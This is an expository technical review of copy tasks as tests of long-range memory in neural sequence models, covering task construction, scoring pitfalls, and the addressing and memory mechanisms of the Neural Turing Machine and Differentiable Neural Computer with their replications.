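# Copy tasks as tests of long-range memory in neural sequence models, from the Neural Turing Machine to long-input architectures

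## What a copy task asks of a model

In a copy task, a neural network reads a string of random symbols and then has to write it out, either in the original order or backwards. Because the symbols are random, the network cannot infer one from the rest of the input, so a correct copy shows that information about every symbol reached the place where the network wrote it. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) trained a network with an external memory to copy strings of up to 20 random bytes. *General-purpose, long-context autoregressive modeling with Perceiver AR* (Hawthorne, Jaegle and colleagues, 2022) trained a network that reversed a string of 65,535 random bytes without an error.

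The networks in question read a sequence of tokens, a token being one symbol, and they differ mainly in how they hold on to what they have read. A recurrent network carries a state, a vector of fixed length, from each step to the next. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, write the standard update as

h(t) = σ(W·x(t) + U·h(t−1))

where x(t) is the new token (as a vector), h(t−1) is the old state, W and U are matrices that training adjusts, and σ squashes each entry into a fixed range. The output at step t depends on h(t) alone. Anything the network will need from the first token therefore has to survive every update in between. The LSTM (long short-term memory), the recurrent network that appears most often in this literature, adds gates that control what enters the state and what stays there.

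An attention model, usually a transformer, stores a vector for every token it has read. To produce an output, it compares a query vector with all the stored ones and takes an average weighted towards the best matches. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, stress that this store grows in proportion to the input, while a recurrent state has a fixed number of bits. A recurrent network can fail at copying because it runs out of room or overwrites what it held, whereas an attention model still has a vector for the symbol but can give the most weight to the wrong one.

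### Building the task

The experimenter first draws a payload, a string of n symbols, each picked independently and with equal probability from K possible ones. A delimiter, a token that never occurs inside the payload, marks its end. The recall phase follows, n steps in which the network has to output the payload. Training minimises a loss, a measure of how little probability the network gave to the correct token, counted only over the recall phase.

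The loss leaves out the first half of the sequence because the payload symbols are random. No network can predict them as they arrive, so each adds an average of log2 K bits to the loss, however good the network is. For bytes, that is 8 bits per token. If the loss covered both halves, a perfect copier would still average 4 bits per token, and half of the training signal would be noise, which is the reason Hawthorne and colleagues give for leaving the first half out. Most versions of the task do the same in some form. *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) replaces discrete symbols with 100 vectors of ten real numbers between −1 and 1, and the delimiter with a flag that switches on during recall, but it also counts the error only in the recall phase.

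Randomness also fixes the odds of guessing correctly. With random bytes, a guess is right once in 256 times, and ten guesses in a row are right about once in 10^24. The odds aren't fixed for ordinary text, because a model that has lost a word can often infer it from the words around it. Jelassi and colleagues tested how much this matters by asking pretrained language models to copy passages of web text, and then the same passages with the words shuffled. All the models did worse on the shuffled text. The models with a fixed-size state were affected most, and even the largest of them copied no shuffled string of 300 tokens correctly. Shuffled words are still far from uniformly random, so the comparison probably understates how much natural text helps.

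A copy task must also prevent the network from storing the answers in its weights during training. *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory* (Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues, 2015) uses strings of 8 to 64 symbols from an alphabet of 128, which gives close to 10^135 possible strings, so no training run can cover a noticeable fraction of them. *CogScale* (Bendi-Ouis, de Coudenhove and Hinaut, 2026) generates new strings throughout training for the same reason.

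### Straight and mirror order

Take the payload 5 1 8 3 and leave the delimiter out for the moment. A straight copy reproduces it in the original order, a mirror copy in reverse:

```
position          1 2 3 4   5 6 7 8    distance back to the source
straight copy     5 1 8 3   5 1 8 3    4 4 4 4
mirror copy       5 1 8 3   3 8 1 5    1 3 5 7
```

In a straight copy of n symbols, the symbol at position i reappears at position n + i, so the distance is n for every symbol. In a mirror copy it reappears at position 2n + 1 − i, so the distance is 2n + 1 − 2i, which takes every odd value from 1 to 2n − 1 as recall proceeds. The average distance is n in both cases, but a straight copy tests retrieval only at that distance, while a single mirrored string tests it at n different distances. A delimiter between the input and the copy adds one to each distance.

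The order of the input relative to the output affects how easily a recurrent network learns. When Sutskever and colleagues trained LSTMs to translate English into French, reversing the English sentences raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 25.9 to 30.6. They note that reversal leaves the average distance between corresponding words unchanged but brings the first few words of the two sentences close together. They suggest that training can link these nearby pairs first and then more distant ones, though they call this explanation incomplete. The shortest distance a network has to bridge is called the minimal time lag. *Mogrifier LSTM* (2019), which introduces an LSTM whose input and state repeatedly rescale each other, uses the mirror version of the copy task so that this lag doesn't affect the comparison.

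Mirror copies can also be harder than straight copies. Grefenstette and colleagues trained the same four-layer LSTM on both orders, then tested it on strings longer than any in training. On average, it got through half of the string before its first error on straight copies and 15% on mirror copies.

The two orders also suit different kinds of memory. Grefenstette and colleagues gave an LSTM either a queue, which returns the oldest item first, or a stack, which returns the newest first. On strings longer than those in training, the network with the queue made perfect straight copies every time and no perfect mirror copies, while the network with the stack had the opposite results. So a model may fail on one order only because its memory returns items in the other. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares 24 architectures on small synthetic tasks, lists three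 names for the mirror copy ("sequence reversal", "reverse" and "palindrome") and warns that success on one task does not establish the broader capability. *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (2026) uses the palindrome version to test whether a model can store items in order, as opposed to storing key-value pairs.

A network can find the next symbol in two ways. With content-based addressing, it searches the payload for the last few symbols it wrote and outputs the symbol that came after them (or, in a mirror copy, the one that came before). With position-based addressing, it keeps track of its place in the payload and moves one position forward or back at each step, regardless of what the symbols are.

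In a straight copy, the place to read stays at a constant distance from the place to write, as *Monotonic Location Attention for Length Generalization* (2023) observes. That distance is n, the length of the string, so the position rule is almost trivial when every string has the same length. If the length varies, the network has to work out the distance for each string from the delimiter's position.

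### The size of the payload

A payload of n symbols, each with K possible values, has K^n equally likely forms, so storing it takes n log2 K bits. The memory needed therefore depends on vocabulary size as well as length. A hundred tokens from the 1,000-symbol vocabulary in *Mogrifier LSTM* take 997 bits, while 128 tokens from the 128-symbol alphabet of Grefenstette and colleagues take only 896. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), a study of how transformers learn, uses much smaller payloads of 16 symbols with 16 possible values each, or 64 bits.

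| Set-up | Possible symbols | Length | Payload in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| Graves and colleagues, longest in training | 256 | 20 | 160 |
| Grefenstette and colleagues, longest in testing | 128 | 128 | 896 |
| *Mogrifier LSTM*, longest with this vocabulary | 1,000 | 200 | about 1,990 |
| Jelassi and colleagues, longest in testing | 26 | 1,000 | about 4,700 |

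The size of a recurrent network's state sets a hard limit on how many different payloads it can copy. A state of b bits can take 2^b values. If there are more possible payloads than that, some of them lead to the same state, and no later computation can recover which one the network was given.

The bit count also helps interpret the loss. In the experiment in *Mogrifier LSTM*, one network reads the payload and passes its final state to a second network, which writes the copy. If the state carried no information, the second network's loss would be at least about 10 bits per token (log2 of 1,000). The payload's size in bits minus the total loss is therefore a lower bound on the information the state carried. Both the LSTM and the Mogrifier brought the loss to zero at 50 and 100 tokens, so each passed on at least 997 bits at the longer length. The Mogrifier did considerably better on payloads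 longer than 100 tokens.

### What decides the meaning of a score

Success on the copy task can show different things about a network, depending largely on whether the experimenter varied the payload (the amount of information to store) or the delay (the number of steps between reading a symbol and having to output it). In a plain copy task, the two grow together because a longer string contains more bits and also puts each symbol further from its copy. A network that fails at length 200 may lack the capacity to store the string, or it may have enough capacity but lose information over time.

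Some experimenters add blank steps so that they can vary the delay separately from the amount to be remembered. The copying memory task fixes a small payload, typically ten symbols, and puts a long run of blanks before recall. Ziv (2019), in *Depth Enables Long-Term Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested delays of up to 1,500 steps and, in separate experiments, payloads of 30 to 200 symbols. Stacking more recurrent layers helped with both, even at an equal number of parameters. Bendi-Ouis and colleagues provide separate settings for string length, silent delay and number of distinct symbols, and a companion task, selective copying, in which the network must also skip filler. In another of their tasks, postcasting, the network repeats a continuous stream a fixed number of steps late. It needs to remember only the symbols it has yet to output, however long the stream runs. This takes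 about 8 bits with 3 distinct symbols and a lag of 5 steps, and 45 bits with 8 distinct symbols and a lag of 15. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) varies the size of the state along with the length of a mirrored string, which shows how much of the available capacity a training method uses.

If the test strings are no longer than the training strings, a network can score perfectly with a procedure that works only at those lengths. Succeeding on longer strings is called length generalisation. The four-layer LSTM of Grefenstette and colleagues copied 98% of strings perfectly at its training lengths of 8 to 64, but only 1% at lengths of 65 to 128. Jelassi and colleagues trained every model on strings of up to 50 tokens until it made no errors at those lengths, then tested it on strings of up to 1,000. The transformers' accuracy declined gradually, while that of the LSTM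 and Mamba, a newer model with a fixed-size state, dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 tokens.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that Mamba's drop was not caused by its state filling up. When trained on strings of up to 300 tokens, Mamba learned to copy, although it needed about a hundred times as many examples as the transformers. A state that can hold 300 tokens can also hold 60, so Mamba had apparently learned something narrower than copying from the short strings.

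The input during recall also matters. Graves and colleagues left it blank, so their network had to keep track of its own place in the string. When a language model generates text, each token it writes becomes part of its input. Grefenstette and colleagues and Jelassi and colleagues let the model generate the whole copy this way, so a wrong token goes back in and may cause more errors. Zuhri and colleagues instead use teacher forcing: they put the correct copy in the input and collect all the predictions in one pass. The model then predicts the sixth symbol with the correct first five in its input, even if its own prediction for the fifth was wrong.

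Teacher forcing can be an easier test than generation when scored by token accuracy, the share of individual symbols that are right. It makes no difference to exact-copy accuracy, the share of whole strings without a single error, as long as the model always outputs its most probable token. The model receives the same inputs under both procedures until its first error, so either both copies are correct or neither is. Blank recall is a different task from either because it withholds the symbols just written. A network needs those symbols to find its place by content, unless it holds them in its own memory.

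Token accuracy can be much higher than exact-copy accuracy. If each token is right with probability p and errors are independent, a whole string of n tokens is right with probability p^n. For a string of 1,000 tokens, that probability is about 0.37 when p = 0.999 and about 1 in 23,000 when p = 0.99.

Thresholds for success also differ in whether they score whole strings or single characters. Zuhri and colleagues count a task as solved when at least 90% of strings are perfect, which for their 128-token payloads requires a token accuracy of about 0.9992. Ziv's criterion is more than 99% accuracy on each character, and a network copying 200-character strings could meet it with only about 13% of them fully correct. Token accuracy also needs to be corrected for chance when the alphabet is small, since guessing among 8 symbols is right one time in eight. Jelassi and colleagues report sudden jumps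 in exact-copy accuracy during training, and attribute them partly to the measure, because the same runs give smoother curves when scored by character.

Real errors are seldom independent, though, and how they cluster helps show how a model fails. Grefenstette and colleagues report both the share of strings copied perfectly and the average share of each string copied before the first error. For the four-layer LSTM on longer straight copies, these figures are 0.01 and 0.50. If errors were scattered at random, at a rate that left 1% of strings intact, the second figure would be about 0.2. The LSTM therefore typically copied a long opening stretch correctly before its first error. A single error can also cause many more. In one test on a string of 120 vectors, the network of Graves and colleagues wrote one vector twice, and every vector after it came out one step late.

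## The Neural Turing Machine learns to copy, 2014

The Neural Turing Machine (NTM) keeps its memory outside the network that does the computing. Graves and colleagues modelled it on the Turing machine, a theoretical computer whose head moves along a tape and reads or writes one cell at a time. Such a head is hard to train by gradient descent, the standard method, which improves a network through many small changes to its parameters. Because the head either moves or stays, a small parameter change usually has no effect on the output and so gives no indication of which changes would help. The NTM's heads instead act on every cell at once, to different degrees, and those degrees can change smoothly. After training on the copy task, each head acts almost entirely on one cell at a time, much like the head of a Turing machine.

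### Controller, memory and heads

The memory is a matrix with N rows, called locations, each of which holds M numbers. The copy experiment used 128 locations of 20 numbers. A neural network called the controller operates the memory. At each step it receives the new token and what the machine read from memory at the previous step, and it produces the output and the settings for one or more read and write heads. The controller can be an LSTM, which has its own state, or a feedforward network, which has none and so must store in the matrix anything it needs at later steps.

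Each head has a weighting w, which consists of N numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, one for each location. A read head returns the average of all the locations under this weighting. A write head first erases and then adds, using an erase vector e (with entries between 0 and 1) and an add vector a, both from the controller:

```
read     r = Σ_i w(i) · M(i)
write    M(i) ← M(i) · (1 − w(i) · e) + w(i) · a
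```

Multiplication by the bracketed term is entry by entry. The vector a replaces the old contents of location i when w(i) is 1 and e consists of ones, and the location stays unchanged when w(i) is 0.

The controller produces a few settings, and fixed formulas turn them into the N weights. The number of trained parameters therefore doesn't depend on the number of memory locations, so an experimenter can give a trained network a larger memory.

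### How a head finds its place

The formulas form a chain, in which each line works on the result of the one before:

```
content         c(i) = exp(β · K(k, M(i))) / Σ_j exp(β · K(k, M(j)))
                with K(x, y) = x·y / (|x| · |y|)
interpolation   v(i) = g · c(i) + (1 − g) · w_old(i)
shift           u(i) = Σ_j v(j) · s(i − j)
sharpening      w(i) = u(i)^γ / Σ_j u(j)^γ
```

The content step compares every location with a key k, a vector from the controller. It uses cosine similarity, K, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The key strength β sets how far the best match outweighs the rest. If one of 128 locations matches the key exactly and the others have a similarity of 0, the matching location gets 54% of the weight at β = 5 and 99.4% at β = 10.

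The interpolation gate g lies between 0 and 1. At g = 1 the head uses the weighting from the content lookup, and at g = 0 it starts instead from its own weighting at the previous step, w_old.

The shift then moves the weighting along the memory. The vector s gives a share to each permitted move, such as one location back, no move, or one location forward. If the forward move gets the whole share, the weighting moves forward by one location. Locations wrap around, so the first follows the last.

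A softmax, the usual function for producing the shares, can't give any move a share of exactly 0, so each shift spreads the weight over several locations. Graves and colleagues give the example of a head focused on one location, with shares of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for moving back, staying and moving forward. After one step, the location has 0.8 of the weight and each neighbour has 0.1. Sharpening raises every weight to the power γ, which is at least 1, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With γ = 2, the squares are 0.01, 0.64 and 0.01. They sum to 0.66, so the centre gets 0.64/0.66, or about 0.97.

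This correction matters more for longer strings. Without it, the same leak would leave 0.66 of the weight on the centre after two steps and about 0.2 after twenty. By then, a read would return a blend of many neighbouring locations. With γ = 2 at every step, the weight on the centre settles at about 0.96, because each sharpening removes as much blur as the next shift adds.

*HyperENTM* (2017) describes a version of the NTM that Greve, Jacobsen and Risi trained with an evolutionary method instead of gradients. Its head moves by whole locations, so there is no blur to correct. The model perfectly copied strings longer than those in training.

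The chain addresses memory by content when the gate is open and by position when it is closed. Graves and colleagues call the second method location-based addressing. A head can also combine the two by looking up an item and then stepping to its neighbour. Graves and colleagues found a built-in shift essential for some forms of generalisation, although content lookup could in principle replace it if each location stored its own address among its contents.

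### Copying three vectors

Let the payload be three vectors, A, B and C, and let both heads start at location 0. The following settings would copy it:

| Step | Input | Gate g | Shift | Head arrives at | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | +1 | 1 | write A |
| 2 | B | 0 | +1 | 2 | write B |
| 3 | C | 0 | +1 | 3 | write C |
| 4 | delimiter | 1 (lookup finds 1) | −1 | 0 | none |
| 5 | blank | 0 | +1 | 1 | read A, output A |
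| 6 | blank | 0 | +1 | 2 | read B, output B |
| 7 | blank | 0 | +1 | 3 | read C, output C |

The lookup in step 4 needs a key. A location holds 20 numbers and a payload vector has only 8, so the network can store a mark beside A and use it as the key. The gate and the shift depend only on the kind of input (payload, delimiter or blank), not on the length of the string, so the same procedure copies any string that fits in the memory. It also needs little change for a mirror copy. The read head starts from the last location written and shifts by −1, without a jump. By contrast, the queue and the stack of Grefenstette and colleagues each return items in only one order.

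Graves and colleagues found essentially this procedure when they plotted the heads of a trained network during a test string. Each head's weighting was concentrated on one location and moved along by one location per step. The read head visited the same locations as the write head, in the same order, and the vectors it retrieved matched those the write head had added. They summarised this behaviour as a short program: write each vector and advance until the delimiter comes, return to the start, then read and advance. They thought the network could not have copied longer strings without shifting from its previous weighting, and would probably have lost precision without sharpening. They inferred both points from how the machine works, and report no copy experiment with either part removed.

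Faria and Candido Junior (2026), in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, showed that a network can still copy without content lookup. They built a simplified NTM whose heads can only shift and trained it to write a string out twice in a row. Training inputs had up to 40 symbols, and the best run was perfect on inputs of 41 to 120. Such a network could avoid having to jump back to the start of the string by leaving its read head at the first location until the delimiter arrives. Unlike the 2014 network, this one also received its own earlier outputs as input during recall, which made it easier to keep its place.

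### The copy experiment

Each training string consisted of 1 to 20 random 8-bit vectors, with the length chosen at random, and the input was blank during recall. Graves and colleagues compared an NTM with a feedforward controller, an NTM with an LSTM controller, and an LSTM without external memory. The feedforward NTM had one head, 100 controller units and 17,162 parameters. The LSTM-controlled NTM had 67,561 parameters, and the plain LSTM, with three layers of 256 units, had 1,352,969.

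Both NTMs learned much faster than the LSTM and reached a lower loss. The LSTM had nearly 80 times as many parameters as the smaller NTM, so a shortage of parameters can't explain the gap. But it could store less data at run time, with 768 memory cells against the 2,560 numbers in the NTM's memory matrix.

The LSTM copied strings of up to 20 vectors almost perfectly, but its performance worsened rapidly on longer strings. The number of vectors it copied correctly before its first error also fell as the strings got longer. If it had stored the first 20 vectors and dropped the rest, that number would have stayed the same. Graves and colleagues suggest that the LSTM has trouble retaining information for long periods.

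The NTM copied strings of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At 120 vectors, six times the longest training length, it made a few more single-bit errors, in addition to the duplication described earlier. The later vectors stayed out of position because of the addressing scheme. When a head shifts from its previous location, any error in that location carries over to the next step, and a blank input contains no information that could correct it.

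The memory could hold only 128 vectors. When a string was longer, the write head wrapped around to the beginning and overwrote the first vectors. The 120-vector string held 960 bits, compared with 524,280 in the string that Hawthorne and colleagues' network reversed eight years later.

For sequences longer than those in training, Graves and colleagues show individual test examples but give no error rates. The plots show that the NTM and the LSTM behave very differently, but not whether the duplicated vector was a common or rare error.

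### Repeat copy and associative recall

In repeat copy, the network receives a string and a number, and must write the string out that many times and then produce an end marker. Graves and colleagues trained the NTM and an LSTM on strings of 1 to 10 vectors with 1 to 10 repetitions. Both learned the task perfectly, but the NTM learned much faster. Graves and colleagues were surprised that the LSTM did better here than on plain copying, and attributed this to the shorter strings and a larger LSTM, with 5.3 million parameters.

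Graves, Wayne and Danihelka then doubled the string length and the number of repetitions in the repeat copy task, one at a time. The LSTM failed both tests. The NTM handled the longer strings almost perfectly. It also kept repeating the string fairly accurately past ten repetitions, but it failed to track the count and produced the end marker after every copy from the eleventh on. The network received the number of repetitions as a single value, rescaled to a mean of zero and a variance of one, and the researchers suspect that this representation doesn't generalize beyond the training range. The head movements show the copy procedure with a loop added. After each pass, the read head appears to visit an intermediate location that sends it back to the start, which they compare to a "goto" statement.

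Associative recall tests whether the network can follow a link from one item to another. The network sees a list of items, each made of three 6-bit vectors. It is then shown one of those items again and has to output the item that came next in the list. Training lists had 2 to 6 items. The NTM reached almost zero loss within about 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM had not reached zero after a million. With a feedforward controller, the NTM was nearly perfect on lists of up to 12 items and had an average loss below 1 bit per sequence on lists of 15.

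In this task, when a separator arrives after an item, the network writes a compressed summary of that item to memory. When the query comes, the network computes the same summary again, uses content lookup to find the matching location, and shifts by one to where the next item begins. Graves and colleagues worked this out from the memory contents and head positions during one test sequence.

### Replications and training stability

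Graves and colleagues published no code, so other researchers had to rebuild the machine from the paper. Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, supplied the missing error rates for long strings. Aleš used the original architecture with a feedforward controller and the same memory size, and again trained on strings of up to 20 vectors. To keep the test strings separate from the training strings, Aleš trained only on strings in which the ones and zeros were unequal in number and tested only on strings in which they were equal. Each test used 10,000 strings:

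| Task | Test | Strings with any error |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 10, 20 or 30 vectors | 0 |
| Copy | 50 vectors | 13 |
| Copy | 120 vectors | 36 |
| Repeat copy | 20 vectors, 10 repetitions | 78 |
| Repeat copy | 20 vectors, 20 repetitions | 104 |
| Repeat copy | 10 vectors, 20 repetitions | 4,418 |

At 120 vectors, 99.6% of the copies were exact. The other 36 each had one wrong bit, with no duplicated or missing vectors. The error in the 2014 plot was therefore specific to one trained network and is not a limit of the architecture.

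The repeat-copy results are harder to explain. After training on up to 10 vectors and 10 repetitions, the network did well when Aleš doubled both numbers, but made errors in 44% of strings when only the repetitions increased. Aleš offers no explanation. The figures for both tasks come from a trained network that worked, so they don't show how often training succeeds.

Other early attempts suggest that training the NTM was often unreliable. Zhang, Yu and Zhou (2015), in *Structured Memory for Neural Turing Machines*, trained each model at least five times. On the copy task, an NTM with one read and one write head learned much more slowly than one with two of each, and the larger version had sudden jumps in its loss. On associative recall, the original NTM rarely converged. Each training step used new random strings, so the network is very unlikely to have been memorising examples, although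 Zhang, Yu and Zhou interpret the jumps as a sign of overfitting. They also mention the random starting parameters as a possible cause of the failed runs. Two of their three modified designs, which blend the contents of one memory into a second, converged more often and had fewer jumps. *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Soft and Hard Addressing Schemes* (2016), however, reports a success for the standard NTM on associative recall at the longest training length.

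One cause of trouble turned out to be what the memory contains before the first write. The 2014 paper says only that the network resets the memory to "bias values" before each string. Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, examined seven open-source versions and found that five filled the memory with random numbers, one with a small constant, and one with values learned in training. They compared the three methods, with ten training runs for each method on each task. The constant, 0.000001 in every entry, was the fastest throughout. The table shows how long the other two took to reach near-zero error, as a multiple of the time with the constant:

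| Task | Learned values | Random values |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 3.5 | not solved in the time allowed |
| Repeat copy | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| Associative recall | 1.15 | 5.3 |

Collier and Beel suggest that random initial contents may put the memory in a state that did not occur in training. The formulas point to two more specific problems. The content lookup compares the key with every location, including unused ones, and random values can resemble the key by chance. A write also adds to whatever the erase step leaves behind, so leftover random values can contaminate the stored vector. If every location instead starts at the same tiny constant, the lookup scores all unused locations equally, and their initial contents add almost nothing to what is written. The constant can't be exactly zero, because the cosine similarity divides by the length of the stored vector.

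With this change, Collier and Beel's NTM learned to copy four to five times faster than an LSTM, and about as fast as the best published results. They tested only at the training lengths, so their experiments confirm the 2014 paper's results on learning speed but not those on longer strings.

In three of the seven open-source versions, the training gradients also sometimes turned into NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation) and the run failed. Faria and Candido Junior trace this kind of failure to the sharpening formula. A high exponent can make every weight so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the rescaling then divides zero by zero. If the weight is spread evenly over 128 locations, an exponent of 22 causes this in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Collier and Beel had kept the controller's outputs between −20 and 20, which also limits the exponent. Faria and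 Candido Junior instead calculate with logarithms, which gives the same result without rounding the weights to zero.

Faria and Candido Junior then trained this more stable NTM on six tasks, including reversing a string and writing it out twice, with ten runs per task. Training inputs had up to 40 symbols, and test inputs had 41 to 120. The best NTM runs were perfect on both string tasks, while the best LSTM runs had an exact-copy accuracy of 0.14 on reversal and 0.09 on the double copy. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), the source of these tasks, had likewise found that LSTMs and transformers can't duplicate strings much longer than those in training, and that networks with an external stack or tape do better. The inputs held little information, at most 120 bits, because each symbol had only two possible values. Faria and Candido Junior also enlarged the memory from 96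 locations in training to 256 for the tests, which avoided the overwriting that had limited the 2014 network.

Even with the stable formula, only 35% of the NTM runs across the six tasks were perfect on the longer inputs. Most of the others came close, and the average accuracy over all runs was 0.97. Accuracy usually fell gradually as the inputs got longer.

The NTM is also slow because each weighting depends on the previous one, so it must process a sequence one step at a time. In a speed test by Faria and Candido Junior, it took 5.2 seconds to process a batch of eight sequences of 65,536 steps each. Their simplified version, which can process all the steps in parallel, took 0.28 seconds.

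The tasks from the 2014 paper are still in use. *Continuous Memory Machines* tests its networks on three of them: copying, recall and sorting. Its ten baselines don't include the NTM, but they do include its successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer, which also tracks which memory locations are in use and the order in which it wrote to them.

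## The Differentiable Neural Computer and larger memories, 2015 to 2016

The Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC) keeps the NTM's basic design, a controller that reads from and writes to a memory matrix, but changes how the heads choose locations in memory. In *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016) attribute this change to three faults in the NTM, all of which arise because it stores a string in neighbouring locations.

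The NTM has no mechanism to stop one stored string from overwriting another. If it writes one string from location 10 onwards and later starts another at location 7, the fourth vector of the new string overwrites the first vector of the old one. It also can't mark a location as free when the contents are no longer useful, which limits how well it can reuse memory during a long task. Finally, it loses the order of its writes when the write head jumps. If the write head stores A and B in locations 7 and 8, then jumps to location 30 and stores C, a read head that steps forward from B arrives at location 9 and misses C.

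The DNC instead allocates one free location at a time, anywhere in the memory, so a string no longer needs an unbroken block of locations. But a vector's location no longer indicates its place in the string, and the DNC has to record the order separately.

### Finding a free location

Every location i has a usage u(i) between 0 (free) and 1 (in use). Before each write, the DNC updates the usages according to what the heads did at the previous step, then computes an allocation weighting a that favours free locations:

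```
retention     ψ(i) = Π_r (1 − f_r · w_r(i))
usage         u(i) ← (u(i) + w_w(i) − u(i) · w_w(i)) · ψ(i)
allocation    a(φ_j) = (1 − u(φ_j)) · u(φ_1) · … · u(φ_(j−1))
```

Here w_w is the previous weighting of the write head and w_r is the previous weighting of read head r. Writing to a location raises its usage towards 1, and only the free gates can lower it. The controller sets one free gate f_r, between 0 and 1, for each read head. If a head has just read location 3 with its full weight and its free gate is 1, then ψ(3) is 0 and the location becomes free.

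The free list φ contains all the locations in order from least to most used. If a memory has three locations with usages of 0.2, 0.9 and 1, the first gets an allocation weight of 0.8, the second gets 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the third gets 0. If every usage is 1, all the weights are 0, and the controller can't allocate a location until it frees one.

The write head can use this weighting, look up an existing vector by content in order to change it, or write nothing:

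```
write weighting    w_w = g_w · (g_a · a + (1 − g_a) · c)
```

The gate g_a switches between allocation and the content lookup c, which works as in the NTM. Setting the gate g_w to 0 leaves the whole memory unchanged.

An experimenter can enlarge the DNC's memory after training, as with the NTM. Graves and colleagues trained a DNC with 256 locations to follow paths through graphs, then tested it with different memory sizes. With more locations, it could handle larger graphs, which is consistent with their finding that it stored each connection in a separate location.

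### Recording the order of writes

The DNC records the order in a link matrix L, which has a row and a column for every location. L(i, j) is close to 1 if the DNC wrote to location i directly after location j. To keep the matrix up to date, it also needs a precedence weighting p, which marks the location it wrote to last:

```
link          L(i, j) ← (1 − w_w(i) − w_w(j)) · L(i, j) + w_w(i) · p(j)
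precedence    p(i) ← (1 − Σ_j w_w(j)) · p(i) + w_w(i)
```

The link update comes first and uses the old precedence. The diagonal of L stays at 0, so no location links to itself.

Take a memory of four locations in which the DNC writes A to location 3, B to location 1 and C to location 4, each with its full weight:

| Write | Location | Last location before this write | New link |
|---|---|---|---|
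| A | 3 | none | none |
| B | 1 | 3 | L(1, 3) = 1 |
| C | 4 | 1 | L(4, 1) = 1 |

After the third write, the matrix is:

```
           j=1  j=2  j=3  j=4
i=1         0    0    1    0
i=2         0    0    0    0
i=3         0    0    0    0
i=4         1    0    0    0
```

The link from A to B survives the third write, which touches neither location. If the DNC later overwrote B, the first term of the link update would delete both links, and the new vector would follow C in the order.

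A read head moves along the links when the DNC multiplies the head's previous weighting by L, or by L with its rows and columns swapped (Lᵀ):

```
forward     f = L · w_r
backward    b = Lᵀ · w_r
```

If the head is on location 3, where A is stored, the forward product picks out column 3. Its only 1 is in row 1, so the head moves to location 1, where B is stored. The next forward step takes it to C. From C, the backward product picks out row 4 and moves the head back to B, and the next backward step takes it to A.

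The links are this clean only if each write puts its full weight on one location. Suppose each write instead puts a weight of 0.9 on the right location and none anywhere else. Each link then has a strength of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a head that starts on A has only 0.66 of its weight on C after two forward steps. The DNC has no sharpening step like the NTM's to restore the lost weight. To copy a long string by links alone, it therefore has to learn to write with almost full weight.

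### Reading backwards

The controller combines three ways of reading, using shares that add up to 1:

```
read weighting    w_r = π_b · b + π_c · c + π_f · f
```

The read mode consists of three shares, π_b, π_c and π_f, for the backward, content and forward weightings. For a straight copy, the head could find the first vector by content lookup and then read forwards. Graves and colleagues observed both kinds of reading when a DNC answered questions about routes on the London Underground. One read head followed the links forwards to retrieve the instructions in order, while another used content lookup to find the stations.

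A mirror copy needs the backward mode. In the example above, the DNC could also write the delimiter to location 2, find it again by content lookup, and read backwards three times, which would return C, B and A. In *Differentiable neural computers* (2016), an account for general readers, Wayne and Graves describe recall "in sequence or in reverse" as one use of the links. But both copy experiments in the DNC paper use the original order, so they don't show whether a DNC reliably learns to read a whole string backwards.

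### The DNC's two copy experiments

The copy experiments appear only in the paper's extended data, because its main subjects are question answering, graphs and a block puzzle. One tests memory reuse and the other tests the link matrix. Both use a feedforward controller, which can't store the string on its own.

In the first experiment, the DNC received ten random sequences and had to copy each one before the next arrived. The sequences totalled 50 vectors, but the memory had only 10 locations. A plot of the heads shows that the DNC repeatedly reused the same locations. Its allocation gate was active while it wrote, and its free gate was active while it read, so it released each location immediately after reading it.

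The DNC had to store only one sequence at a time, averaging five vectors, so this experiment tests memory reuse rather than capacity. Graves and colleagues report neither an error rate nor a comparison with the NTM. An NTM might well have passed, because its locations form a ring, and a write head that always moved forward by one would overwrite the oldest vectors, which the network had already copied. Free gates matter more when a network stops needing its stored items in an irregular order, which this experiment doesn't test.

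The second experiment used strings of 1 to 100 random six-bit vectors. Graves and colleagues trained 20 networks with the full link matrix, 20 with a sparse version and 20 with none. In the caption to their graph, they define the error rate as the fraction of sequences, out of a batch of 100, that the network copied "with no mistakes". This appears to be a slip for the fraction with at least one mistake, because in the same caption they describe sudden drops in error as the points at which a network learns to copy.

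These drops occurred in the networks with link matrices, with no systematic difference between the full and sparse versions. According to Graves and colleagues, a network can't easily solve the task without the matrix, because it has to recover the vectors in the right order. In principle, it could still do so by storing a distinctive mark with each vector and looking the marks up in turn. The comparison therefore shows that the links make copying much easier to learn, at least for a controller with no state of its own.

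The longest strings held 600 bits. The average length was about 50 vectors, and Hawthorne and colleagues later summarised such results as copies of "about length-50". Graves and colleagues say that the algorithm the DNC learns generalises to longer sequences. However, they report no copying test beyond 100 vectors, whereas the NTM was tested at six times its training length.

### The cost of a larger memory

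A full link matrix for N locations has N² entries, which is 262,144 for 512 locations, the largest memory in the DNC paper, and a trillion for a million locations. The sparse version keeps only the K largest entries of the write and precedence weightings and deletes every link weaker than 1/K. Each row and column of the matrix adds up to at most 1, so at most K links per row remain. With K = 8, 512 locations need at most 4,096 links. The copy experiment used K = 5, and Graves and colleagues saw similar behaviour for values from 2 to 20.

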